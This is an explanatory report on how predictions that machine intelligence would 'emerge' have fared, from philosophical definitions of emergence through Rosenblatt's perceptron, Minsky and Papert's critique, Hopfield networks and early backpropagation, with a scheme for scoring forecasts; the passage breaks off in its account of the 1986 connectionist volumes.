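# The track record of appeals to emergence in predictions about machine intelligence

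## What it means to predict that intelligence will emerge

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted that machine intelligence would arise without anyone designing it, once many simple parts were connected and then trained or left to interact. The parts have been artificial neurons, simulated organisms, small robots, language models and groups of software agents. An appeal to emergence is a prediction of this kind, which relies on an ability arising from scale or interaction rather than from design. Other researchers have often replied that no such ability would arise.

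Predictions that appeal to emergence differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. One is that enough connected units will think. If a million units do not think, a believer can ask for a billion, and then for more. Another is that training the same kind of model with ten times the compute will lower its loss by a specific amount. This prediction can fail as soon as the training run ends, but it claims much less, since loss measures how badly a model predicts, which is hardly what people mean by thinking. Forecasters who make a prediction testable tend to give up some of what made it interesting.

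### Units, training and loss

An artificial neural network consists of units that each do a little arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Whatever a network can do depends on these weights. For example, a unit might respond only when its sum exceeds 0.6. If it receives two inputs of 1 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the sum is 0.5 and the unit does not respond. If the second weight were 0, the sum would be 0.8 and the unit would respond to the same inputs.

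CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the connection strengths in a neural network start out as random numbers, and that a procedure called backpropagation adjusts them until the network is more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. The procedure compares the network's output with the desired one and works out whether slightly increasing each strength would make the error larger or smaller. It then changes each strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next examples. This process is called training, and the numbers it adjusts are called parameters. Large language models, which are trained to predict the next word of a text, have billions or trillions of them. Trained models have learned that apples grow on trees, although no programmer entered that fact.

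Loss scores a model's guesses at the next word of a text, and lower is better. The usual formula is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If the text so far is "apples grow on" and the next word is "trees", giving "trees" a probability of one half produces a loss of 0.69, one eighth produces 2.08, and certainty produces 0. Forecasters quote the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand arithmetic problems marked right or wrong, that researchers use to compare models.

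Benchmark scores do not always improve smoothly as loss falls. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to parameters, data or training compute, and loss has followed them smoothly. Performance on individual tasks is less smooth, as CSET points out, and real-world effects may be harder still to predict from benchmark results. Predicting a useful or dangerous machine from a forecast of loss therefore takes at least two more inferences, one from loss to task performance and one from task performance to real-world effects. Either can be wrong even if the forecast of loss is exactly right.

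### Weak and strong emergence

The English philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, he contrasted two kinds of effect. When two forces push a body, the motion is a resultant, because anyone can trace each force's share in it. Water is an emergent, because it resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen and nobody could trace the steps from the gases to the liquid. Lewes thought a mathematical formula might some day express this hidden process, and that water would count as an emergent until then. On this view, calling an effect emergent means that people cannot yet work out how it arises, and the label stops applying once they can.

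Fifty years later the philosopher C. D. Broad made a stronger claim in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), that the characteristic properties of some wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. Philosophers now call this strong emergence. It amounts to a prediction that certain derivations will never succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the view lost support soon after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry weakened the boundaries between the sciences. It still has defenders, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees one clear case, consciousness (*Varieties of Emergence*, 2002). But forecasts about what machines will be able to do don't require strong emergence, because a network's outputs follow from its parameters and inputs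 by arithmetic.

They do need weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their interactions but is hard to foresee without running or simulating the system. The physicist Philip Anderson gave the best-known argument that this difficulty is serious. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything may obey a few simple laws, but argued that it does not follow that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. His example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before they succeeded, even though they could observe it the whole time. Predicting it from the laws alone, without having observed a superconductor, would presumably have been harder.

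In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system S whose parts change according to a rule D. Bedau defines a large-scale state P of S as weakly emergent if and only if one can derive P from D and the system's external conditions (its starting state and any outside influences), but only by simulation. The standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies when fewer than two or more than three are. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, inside a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau acknowledged having no proof that a shortcut was impossible, but the definition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone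 has found one. If none exists, the steps have to be simulated even with perfect calculating ability.

Another of Bedau's examples suggests that weakly emergent behaviour can still be forecast. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and in general nobody can tell whether a given starting arrangement will soon produce one without running it. But anyone can run many random arrangements and count how many produce gliders. Most do so quickly, and the count yields a law that a random arrangement will soon produce a glider with probability *k*. Scaling laws have a similar basis. Researchers measure the loss of many models and fit a curve to the results; they do not derive the loss from the training procedure. However, Bedau's law covers more arrangements of the kind already sampled, whereas a forecaster who extends a scaling curve assumes that it will hold for models larger than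 any in the sample.

For judging predictions, this report calls an ability or pattern emergent when it belongs to a whole, none of the parts has it, and nobody specified it directly. Chalmers (1990) observed in *Thoughts on emergence* that without the last condition, filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties. He proposed counting interesting properties that the designer did not have as a goal. This is awkward for machine learning, because a laboratory that trained a network in the hope that it would learn to translate, and succeeded, would have to call the ability non-emergent. Under the definition used here, the ability can still count as emergent if the laboratory aimed for it but did not specify it directly.

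The definition is still a broad one. Every ability of a trained network meets it, as CSET notes, including the dull ones. So the fact that an ability would be emergent is almost no evidence about whether it will arrive. (In 2022 a group of researchers, mostly at Google, gave the word a narrower sense, for abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.)

### Four uses of the word

People use "emergence" to explain something that has already happened. When asked why a network can form past tenses, they answer that the ability emerged. In *Interactive Effects of Explicit Emergent Structure*, the cognitive scientists French and Thomas (2015) criticize a similar answer, that changes in the connection strengths produced the outcome, as a bland non-explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* goes further. It argues that the usual definition, taken literally,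 fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent tells us little more than that it is larger than a quark.

Appeals to emergence do seem to have some content. Saying that past tenses emerged in a network means that nobody wrote in the rule "add -ed", and someone could check this by reading the network's code. But it doesn't explain why this ability appeared and another did not, so it doesn't help predict the next case.

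Emergence can also describe a way of building things. In ordinary programming, engineers divide a problem into parts whose joint behaviour they understand, and emergence tends to mean a bug. Connectionists, who try to explain and build intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned, instead specify the low level and hope for the high level, as Chalmers put it. The psychologist James McClelland, a leading connectionist, made emergence the programme's central idea. In *Emergence in Cognitive Science* (2010), he treats the symbols and rules of older theories as approximate descriptions of what simpler processes produce. This building strategy may succeed or fail, but a researcher can adopt it without forecasting anything.

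A forecast of arrival is a claim that some ability will appear, while a forecast of surprise is a claim that it will appear suddenly or without anyone having foreseen it. Forecasts of surprise worry policymakers more, because a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves no time to prepare.

A machine can gain a new ability without surprising its builders, and it can surprise them without becoming intelligent. The mathematician John von Neumann set out to show that a machine could reproduce itself, and he succeeded. *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction* reports that the computer scientist John Holland considered this a great example of emergence, even with every detail known, and offered it to Damper as a refutation of the idea that emergence requires surprise. Chalmers borrowed an example of surprise without intelligence from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which an operating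 system becomes overloaded at around 35 users, though the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. Someone who correctly forecast that this system would surprise its builders would still have been wrong to forecast that it would come to understand its users.

Surprise also depends on the observer, as Damper concludes from the history of Zipf's law. Under this law, a word's frequency in many languages is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common. George Zipf thought the law reflected some intelligent principle of least effort. Benoit Mandelbrot then showed that random typing obeys it too, and in 1992 Wentian Li derived that result from elementary probability theory. A forecast of surprise can therefore be checked only against somebody's expectations, preferably written down beforehand.

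### How to score a prediction

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) shows what a prediction needs before it can be scored. In it, Turing compared a machine to an atomic pile. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, much as an idea put into a machine produces one response and then nothing. Above a critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether something similar happens in minds, and perhaps in machines. His question would make a poor forecast because it gives no date and no unit for measuring the size of a mind. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to imitate a human in conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. A reader in 2000 could check this prediction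 because it includes a test, a number and a date.

We call an appeal to emergence *bare* if it includes no mechanism, measured trend, threshold or date, and *specified* if it includes at least a mechanism or a measured trend, so that results can count against it. The mechanism must be one that could turn out not to work. "The connections will organise themselves" doesn't qualify because it is compatible with any result. Some appeals fall in between, with a date and little else. We can check whether these predictions come true, but the result is only weak evidence about whether emergence was involved.

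Five verdicts cover the cases:

- Right and on time: the ability arrived by the date or at the scale given, and by roughly the route given.
- Right but late: it arrived by that route, but later or at a larger scale. A delay of three years and one of forty both land here, so the length of the delay belongs with the verdict.
- Right for another reason: the ability arrived, but something else produced it. Suppose someone in 1980 had forecast that a large enough network of simple units would beat the world chess champion by 2000. A computer did so in 1997, but it was IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on fast search and on evaluation rules that its engineers had built.
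- Wrong: the date or scale has passed and the ability has not come, or the trend has broken.
- Too vague to score: no result could settle the matter.

A prediction whose date still lies ahead gets no verdict yet.

The word "intelligence" also makes these predictions hard to score, because people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence as separate questions, and connects intelligence with the idea that "less is more". By a standard like that, a model might gain many abilities with scale without becoming intelligent. It is fairest to score forecasters on the ability they named, and to use the "too vague" verdict when they named only intelligence and gave no test for it.

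Predictions that intelligence will *not* emerge are judged the same way. They can also be bare. For example, "no machine will ever really understand" is as hard to score as "connect enough units and it will think". A specified denial names an obstacle, such as a task that networks of a certain design cannot perform at any size. If those networks cannot perform the task, the denial is right, even if a different design performs it later, provided the critic was talking only about the first design.

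If a prediction has no date, only the arrival of machine intelligence can settle it. Its arrival would confirm "it will come eventually" and refute "it will never come," but until then each side can point to the other's failures and wait. Stating a scale or date removes that advantage from both sides. Critics, like enthusiasts, can also be right for reasons other than the ones they gave. A promised ability may fail to appear because the money ran out, while the obstacle the critic named turns out not to exist.

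## The perceptron and its critics, 1958–1969

In the summer of 1958, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo gave a whole issue of its research magazine to one of its psychologists, Frank Rosenblatt, to describe the perceptron, a machine meant to learn to recognise shapes without being told what a shape was. Rosenblatt (1958) fixed a few statistical properties of the wiring and took the rest from a table of random numbers, expecting recognition to come from experience. This was a specified appeal to emergence because it included a mechanism, a set of curves and a claim about the effect of adding units.

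### How the perceptron worked

The perceptron had three kinds of parts. Sensory points formed a sort of retina that registered light. Each point was wired to randomly chosen association units, so any figure on the retina switched on a haphazard collection of them. The association units fed a response unit, which output 1 or 0. In the simplest design, one set of association units pushed the output towards 1 and the other set pushed it towards 0, and the set with the stronger total signal determined the output.

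Learning relied on the assumption that an association unit gains strength whenever it is active and then sends stronger signals. The response unit also sent a signal back to the winning set, which might double the activity of its units, so they gained strength faster than units in the other set. Rosenblatt called this reinforcement. To teach the machine, an experimenter showed it a square and forced the response to 1, then showed it a circle and forced the response to 0. When the experimenter showed the same square again, the units it switched on were stronger in the 1 set than in the 0 set, so the machine answered 1. Circles and squares switch on some of the same units, so training on the circle also strengthened the square's response in the 0 set, but usually too little to reverse the result.

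The harder test was to recognize a square in a new position. Rosenblatt argued that such a square would tend to activate more of the units that had responded to earlier squares than of those that had responded to circles. This works only if the experimenter has already shown squares in many positions. After one square and one circle, the answer could easily be wrong, so he recommended showing 100 to 200 of each.

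For a perceptron with 100 association units in each set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, Rosenblatt calculated a 0.92 probability of a correct answer on a figure from the training and 0.85 on a new one. With endless further training, both probabilities would settle at 0.887, so it would make no difference whether the machine had been shown a figure before.

A ceiling of 0.887 is unimpressive, but adding units would raise it. Rosenblatt drew curves for 100, 200 and 500 units per set and wrote that the probabilities approach 1 as the number grows. This is an early argument from scale, in which adding units to the same design reduces errors along a calculable curve. By Rosenblatt's account, simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed all the main predictions, so the verdict for squares and circles is "right and on time". In the same article, he extended the claim to letters, human profiles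 and types of aircraft, and with slight modifications to speech, but he gave no curves for those.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a better learning rule, which changes connections only after a mistake. If the response unit gives 0 when it should give 1, every active connection to it gains a fixed amount, and in the opposite case each loses that amount. He proved that if any setting of the connections solves the task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, whose doctoral thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) is based partly on interviews with the people involved, writes that the result drew many researchers into the field. The machine that Rosenblatt's group built, the Mark I, filled a room. It had 400 sensory points, 512 association units and 8 response units, and electric motors turned its adjustable connections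 up and down.

### Concepts without a teacher

The 1958 article opened with a larger promise, a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Rosenblatt knew that the design described so far could not do this, because without an experimenter to force its responses it drifted into giving the same answer to everything. To fix this, he let each unit's strength decay at a rate proportional to that strength, so that strengths settled at an equilibrium instead of growing forever. He announced a theorem that such a perceptron could be expected to sort the stimuli of any environment into classes by similarity, and so form meaningful concepts of its own.

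Three years later, Rosenblatt (1961) reported simulation results in *Principles of Neurodynamics*. A perceptron whose connection strengths decayed learned to separate horizontal bars from vertical ones without a teacher, and did best when the decay was about 1 per cent per step. But he had also added a small constant penalty to every connection, and the method relied on horizontal bars passing no strength to vertical ones. When he considered single horizontal bars against pairs of thinner ones, which do overlap, the machine would not learn the difference by itself. He called the results "highly restricted in generality" and the set-up too contrived to be biologically plausible. The original claim covered any environment, so this failure makes it wrong for the simple perceptron. Rosenblatt shifted his hopes to machines with more layers.

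### What Rosenblatt promised and what the Navy expected

The Office of Naval Research had supported the project since July 1957, and a year later it announced the perceptron to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected its embryo computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was much more modest, with a simulated perceptron correctly identifying whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran points out that it sorted the squares by position and did not recognise them as the same object.

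Rosenblatt's own list of applications was more cautious. He wrote that a perceptron could in principle read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He expected translating speech from one language to another to come one stage later, perhaps with a conventional computer to handle the grammar. He called finding references and preparing abstracts for scientists a "definite possibility" and placed automatic landing systems further in the future. He added that nobody could really evaluate such speculation yet, and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

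Rosenblatt later blamed the popular press for the project's reputation, comparing it to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But the extravagant claims do not seem to have come only from journalists and the Navy. A second Times article attributed to him the forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also attributes to him a claim that brains could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious of their existence. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding of the project, told Olazaran that both the Navy office and the laboratory had welcomed the publicity.

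The table scores the main predictions. Any delays are counted from 1968, the later end of Rosenblatt's "two years or ten". This includes delays for the Navy's predictions, since the Navy gave no date in the passage the Times reported.

| Prediction | Source | When and how it arrived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read print | Rosenblatt | From the 1950s for fixed typefaces, by matching letter shapes | Right for another reason |
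| Read handwriting | Rosenblatt | Late 1980s for postal digits, with trained networks; general handwriting came later | Right but late, by about 20 years |
| Respond to spoken commands | Rosenblatt | Consumer products in the 1990s, using statistical models of sound sequences; trained networks took over in the 2010s | Right for another reason |
| Translate speech | Rosenblatt | Mid-2010s, increasingly with trained networks | Right but late, by over 45 years |
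| Prepare abstracts | Rosenblatt | Programs were already picking out key sentences by counting words in 1958; fluent new summaries came around 2020, with language models | Right but late, by about 50 years |
| Land aircraft | Rosenblatt | 1960s, with conventional control engineering | Right for another reason |
| Recognise people and name them | Rosenblatt, in the Times | Mid-2010s, with trained networks | Right but late, by over 45 years |
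| Walk | Navy, in the Times | 1990s on two legs, with engineered control | Right for another reason |
| Talk, see and write | Navy, in the Times | Early 2020s in a single system, with large trained networks | Right but late, by over 50 years |
| Reproduce itself | Navy, in the Times | Programs can copy themselves, but no machine builds its own body unaided | Not arrived, and no date to miss |
| Be conscious | Navy, in the Times | No agreed test exists | Too vague to score |

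The "right but late" verdicts are generous because they count any network that learns its connection strengths from examples as Rosenblatt's route. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* reports that in the late 1980s a Bell Labs team led by Yann LeCun trained machines on many examples of handwriting so that they could read ZIP codes. Those networks learned the strengths of several layers of connections, whereas the Mark I left everything before its association units random and trained only the last step. For a reader who thinks the random wiring was essential to Rosenblatt's forecast, the verdicts would be "right for another reason".

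He also underestimated what networks would eventually do. He expected a conventional computer to supply the grammar for translation, but networks later learned that from examples too. In the mid-1960s, though, the state of the art was modest. A film from those years shows a researcher using a switch marked "wrong / right" to teach a perceptron to tell men from women. When it classes the Beatle George Harrison as a woman, the researcher marks it wrong.

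### Weighted votes and local tests

The best-known critic was Marvin Minsky, who had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx and argued with him publicly at conferences. Around 1963, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at MIT, began a systematic study of what perceptrons could not do, which they published as a book in 1969.

Minsky and Papert, in *Perceptrons*, ignored the motors and the brain analogy and treated the machine as a way of voting. It applies many small tests to a picture X. Each test φ gives 1 or 0, each has a weight α, and the machine answers yes when the weighted total exceeds a threshold θ:

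α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

One of their examples is a seesaw with seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Each test checks whether one place holds a pebble, and the weights run from −3 at the left end to +3 at the right. With a threshold of 0, the machine outputs yes exactly when the seesaw tips to the right. Pebbles on the first and sixth places give −3 + 2 = −1, so the output is no.

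The theory needs some restriction on the tests, because if one test could examine the whole picture and work out the answer, the voting would be unnecessary. So Minsky and Papert asked what a machine can decide when each test is local. Some properties of a whole figure are easy to decide this way. For example, a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, if every point between two of its points is also in the figure. Tests that look at three points each are therefore enough to decide whether a figure is convex.

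Minsky and Papert proved that a diameter-limited perceptron, in which each test sees only points within some fixed distance of one another, cannot decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Their proof uses four figures. Each has three long horizontal lines, one above another, and a short upright stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up, the bottom line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If both go down, the top line is separate and the figure is again in two pieces. If one goes up and the other down, the lines form a single S-shaped path or its mirror image.

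If the lines are much longer than the diameter of any test, no test can cover both ends. Suppose the total for the figure with both strokes up is 1 below the threshold, which correctly gives "not connected". Moving either stroke down alone makes the figure connected, so it must add more than 1 to the total, say 2. Because no test covers both ends, each move adds the same amount whether or not the other stroke has moved. Moving both strokes therefore adds 4, which puts the total 3 above the threshold, and the machine wrongly answers "connected". Any weights that get the first three figures right must get the fourth one wrong.

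This proof does not depend on training or on the number of tests. A builder could add a million more tests of the same diameter and the fourth answer would still be wrong. The proof was therefore a strong reply to the argument from scale, according to which errors would shrink towards zero as builders added units.

Minsky and Papert extended the result to perceptrons whose tests can look at points anywhere on the retina, but only at a limited number of them. Larger tests would help, but on a retina of 100 by 100 points, detecting connectedness takes tests that each look at many hundreds of points. There are so many possible tests of that size that a modest random sample would be unlikely to contain the useful ones.

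### The cost of a bigger machine

Even when suitable weights exist, they may be useless in practice. For some patterns, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grows faster than exponentially with the number of points on the retina. Beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the whole range. In some cases, storing the weights takes more information than storing every figure in the class.

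Rosenblatt's theorem guarantees that training will eventually succeed if a solution exists. Minsky and Papert thought this guarantee had almost no value, because a machine with a finite number of settings could also succeed by trying all of them. The important measure is how much faster training is than this exhaustive search. They showed that for some geometrical tasks, the training time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

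Rosenblatt had already conceded much of this in his 1961 report, where his list of deficiencies starts with excessive size and excessive learning time. He gave the example of adding up a million digits. A simple perceptron would need to represent every possible sequence of a million digits, and the number of sequences is a 1 followed by a million zeros. A machine that took one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about a hundred million states. He also thought that a large enough simple perceptron could learn to duplicate any finite computing machine, and Minsky and Papert agreed that the range of a perceptron had no limit in principle. The useful question was how quickly the required size and learning time grow as the task gets harder. The 1958 curves could not be used to answer it, because they were all for the same task.

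Minsky and Papert also reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with machines of this kind. The machines usually worked well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems got harder, and making them bigger or running them longer seldom helped much. This is the most direct evidence in the book against the argument from scale, and also the least documented. Minsky and Papert gave no figures and said they would mostly not name the works they were criticising. A reader in 1969 had little evidence beyond their word, although Rosenblatt's own list supported the same conclusion.

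Minsky and Papert rejected the hope that a random, general-purpose network would do well at a hard task that nobody had designed it for, but they were not opposed to machines that learn. They thought that learning anything significant at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure". They gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its weights successfully because its tests suited the game. They also thought that the solemn experts who complained of exaggerated claims in the field's early days had been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

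### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply to machines with fixed tests and a single layer of trained weights, not to networks with trained hidden layers, which are layers of units between the input and the output. Training changes the connections into these layers, so the network can build new tests out of the results of old ones.

The smallest example of the difference is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit with two weights cannot compute it. Each input alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together push it further over, although the answer should then be 0. This is also the core of the connectedness proof, in which the figure is in one piece exactly when its two ends differ. Adding a single hidden unit solves the problem if it switches on only when both inputs are 1 and has a weight of −2 into the output unit. With a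 weight of 1 on each input and an output threshold of 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1, so the output is 1, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0.

Setting these weights by hand is easy, but nobody in the 1960s had a reliable rule for learning them. Rosenblatt's 1961 report describes his attempt, a "back-propagating" procedure. If adjusting the final connections did not correct a mistake, the procedure passed the error back, with some probability, to the association units and changed their input connections. In simulations with just 20 association units, this could work better than leaving them fixed. But the network became unstable when those connections changed too readily, and Rosenblatt had no quantitative theory of how well the procedure would perform. Backpropagation, which eventually made such training practical, did not take hold until the 1980s.

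Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with several trained layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Unlike their denial about local tests, which was specific and correct, this one identified no obstacle, and the handwriting readers of the late 1980s showed it was wrong. They had presented it only as intuition, and imagined that a powerful new theorem about learning might overturn it, but later networks worked without any guarantee as strong as Rosenblatt's.

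David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review quoted by Olazaran. He objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the final structure, when its supporters saw it as a temporary step. He also noted that people are bad at judging connectedness. The book's cover showed two patterns, only one of them connected, and hardly anyone could tell which by looking. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, which was how Rosenblatt presented it, but a weaker one of the perceptron as a machine, since an ordinary computer can determine whether a pattern is connected by tracing along its lines.

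### Did XOR end the field?

In a 1961 review article, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and said that a way to train several layers was still missing. Rosenblatt's list of deficiencies appeared the same year. Both came before Minsky and Papert's critique, so the dates do not fit the popular account, in which the pair pointed out that a perceptron cannot compute XOR and the money and researchers then left.

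Olazaran established that two of the three main American projects had also closed before the book came out. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer but, as he recalled, "never succeeded." Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive filters and antennas, where its single-layer learning rule worked very well. At about the same time, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute who had built a similar machine ran short of money and ideas. They hired a former student of Minsky's to teach them the programming language LISP, and went on to build the mobile robot Shakey.

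Minsky's arguments may still have done some of the damage. He had been making them in public since the late 1950s and had consulted for the Stanford Research Institute. Olazaran concludes that they had considerable effect by the mid-1960s and that the book was a final push. This is plausible but rests largely on what participants remembered more than twenty years later. None of the participants Olazaran quotes describes being defeated by a proof. They most often mention that they could not train a second layer, that funds were running out, and that other work was going better.

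Olazaran also argues that nothing in the critics' case was intrinsically compelling, and that it prevailed because they had stronger allies. That goes too far for the theorems, whose truth did not depend on who supported them. It better describes the remark about multilayer machines, for which the critics gave almost no argument, but which many readers took as a judgment on neural networks in general.

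Rosenblatt kept going, but he had trouble raising money well before 1969, according to Marvin Denicoff, who handled such grants at the Office of Naval Research. That office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could offer hundreds of thousands or millions, but it had chosen to back programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt's grants as much larger and blamed their disappearance on the Mansfield Amendment, which, from the 1970 budget onwards, restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use. Neither Denicoff nor the colleague blamed the book for Rosenblatt's funding problems.

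Concern about funding was one of the critics' motives. Minsky told Olazaran that by about 1965 the perceptron groups "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and did not seem to be getting anywhere. He said that he and Papert then tried to work out what such machines could do. Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, came to think that a large machine would have been pointless. Rosenblatt was still working on a large perceptron, named Tobermory and meant to see, hear and speak, in the last years before his death in 1971.

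## Connectionism, 1982–2000

Thirteen years after Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the physicist John Hopfield asked whether computation might arise from large numbers of neurons as magnetism does from large numbers of atoms. Turing had asked a similar question about the atomic pile and left it open. Hopfield answered his own with a mechanism that anyone could check. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network that completes a memory from a fragment. Given "& Wannier, (1941)", for example, an ideal memory of this kind would return the full reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier.

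### How Hopfield's network remembers

Each neuron in the network is either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of on and off states across the whole network. The strength of the connection between two neurons starts at 0. It rises by 1 for each stored memory in which the two are in the same state and falls by 1 for each in which they differ. The neurons then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on, then turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

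Suppose five neurons store the single memory 11100. The first three have connections of +1 to one another and −1 to the last two. If the network starts from the fragment 11000, the third neuron receives 1 + 1 = 2 and turns on, which completes the memory. The totals the other neurons receive leave them unchanged.

With many memories, it is less obvious that the network will ever stop changing. Hopfield showed that it must by defining a quantity that works like energy in physics:

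E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ

Here V is a neuron's state, T is the connection between two neurons, and the sum runs over all pairs. The half corrects for counting each pair twice, so E is minus the sum of the connections among neurons that are on. In the example, it falls from −1 to −3. A neuron turns on only when its total is positive and off only when its total is negative, and either change lowers E by the size of that total. Because the network has a finite number of patterns, E cannot keep falling, and the network comes to rest. The proof requires each connection to have the same strength in both directions, which the storage rule guarantees.

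This shows that the network stops changing, but not that it stops at a memory, which Hopfield tested by simulation. With 30 neurons and five memories, about 85 per cent of random starting patterns led to a stored memory or its exact opposite, which the rule also makes stable. About 10 per cent led to stable patterns with no obvious meaning. When the starting pattern differed from a memory in five neurons or fewer, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 per cent of the time.

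A short calculation shows roughly how many memories Hopfield's network can hold. In a network of 100 neurons, about 50 are on in any one memory, so that memory pushes each neuron towards its correct state with a strength of about 50. The other memories add a random push, typically of size √((n − 1)N/2) for n memories and N neurons. With five memories this is about 14, and it outweighs the correct push about twice in 10,000 cases. With 15 it is about 26, and roughly three neurons in 100 go wrong and then disturb the rest. In Hopfield's simulations, five memories were almost always stable. When the network stored 15, about half settled with fewer than five errors and the others drifted to quite different patterns. Hopfield therefore put the limit at about 0.15 memories per neuron. Adding memories beyond this limit eventually makes all of them irretrievable.

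For large networks, the error rate depends only on the ratio of memories to neurons, so a network twice the size should hold twice as many memories. This was a specified appeal to emergence that included a number. Later calculations for a closely related network gave a limit of about 0.14 memories per neuron, so the verdict is "right and on time". Hopfield also suggested, without giving a number, that spontaneous emergence might connect simple circuits with the abilities of higher nervous systems.

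### Backpropagation and XOR

Hopfield's rule works when the builder knows what state every neuron should be in. Nobody knows this for hidden units, a problem Rosenblatt and Widrow had failed to solve. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, got around it by replacing the on-off unit with one whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight usually has no effect on an on-off unit, so it gives the learning procedure no information. The same change always has some effect on a smooth unit, and the procedure can calculate that effect.

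The calculation starts at the output. The error signal there is (target − output) × output × (1 − output), where the last two factors measure how sensitive the unit is to its input. Suppose both inputs to an XOR network are 1, so the target is 0, but the output is 0.6. The signal is −0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. A hidden unit's signal is this number multiplied by the weight from the hidden unit to the output and by the hidden unit's own sensitivity. If that weight is −2 and the hidden unit's output is 0.5, its signal is −0.144 × −2 × 0.25 = 0.072. The positive sign means the hidden unit should be more active, because its negative weight lowers the output. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight from an active input to the hidden unit rises by 0.036.

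In the run that Rumelhart and colleagues described, a network with one hidden unit solved XOR after 558 passes through the four input patterns. The trained hidden unit switched on only when both inputs were 0, and then turned the output off. In the textbook solution, the hidden unit detects that both inputs are 1. Nobody had specified what the unit should detect. Over hundreds of runs, the network got stuck only twice.

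Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, also measured how the number of hidden units affected learning. The average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. It roughly followed the formula 280 − 33 log₂H, where H is the number of hidden units, so each doubling of H reduced it by about 33. Like Rosenblatt's curves of 1958, Chauvin's curve covered only one task.

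Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines was misplaced, though they acknowledged that they had not yet tried many very complex problems.

### What the 1986 volumes expected to emerge

The backpropagation report became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes published in 1986 that turned connectionism into a movement. In the opening chapter, "The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing", McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton ask what makes people smarter than machines, and answer that the brain's architecture is better suited to weighing many uncertain clues at once. For example, a reader can identify three smudged letters, each ambiguous alone, because only one combination makes a word. In a network, units can represent possible letters and connections can represent which letters fit together, so that all the clues affect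 one another until the network settles.

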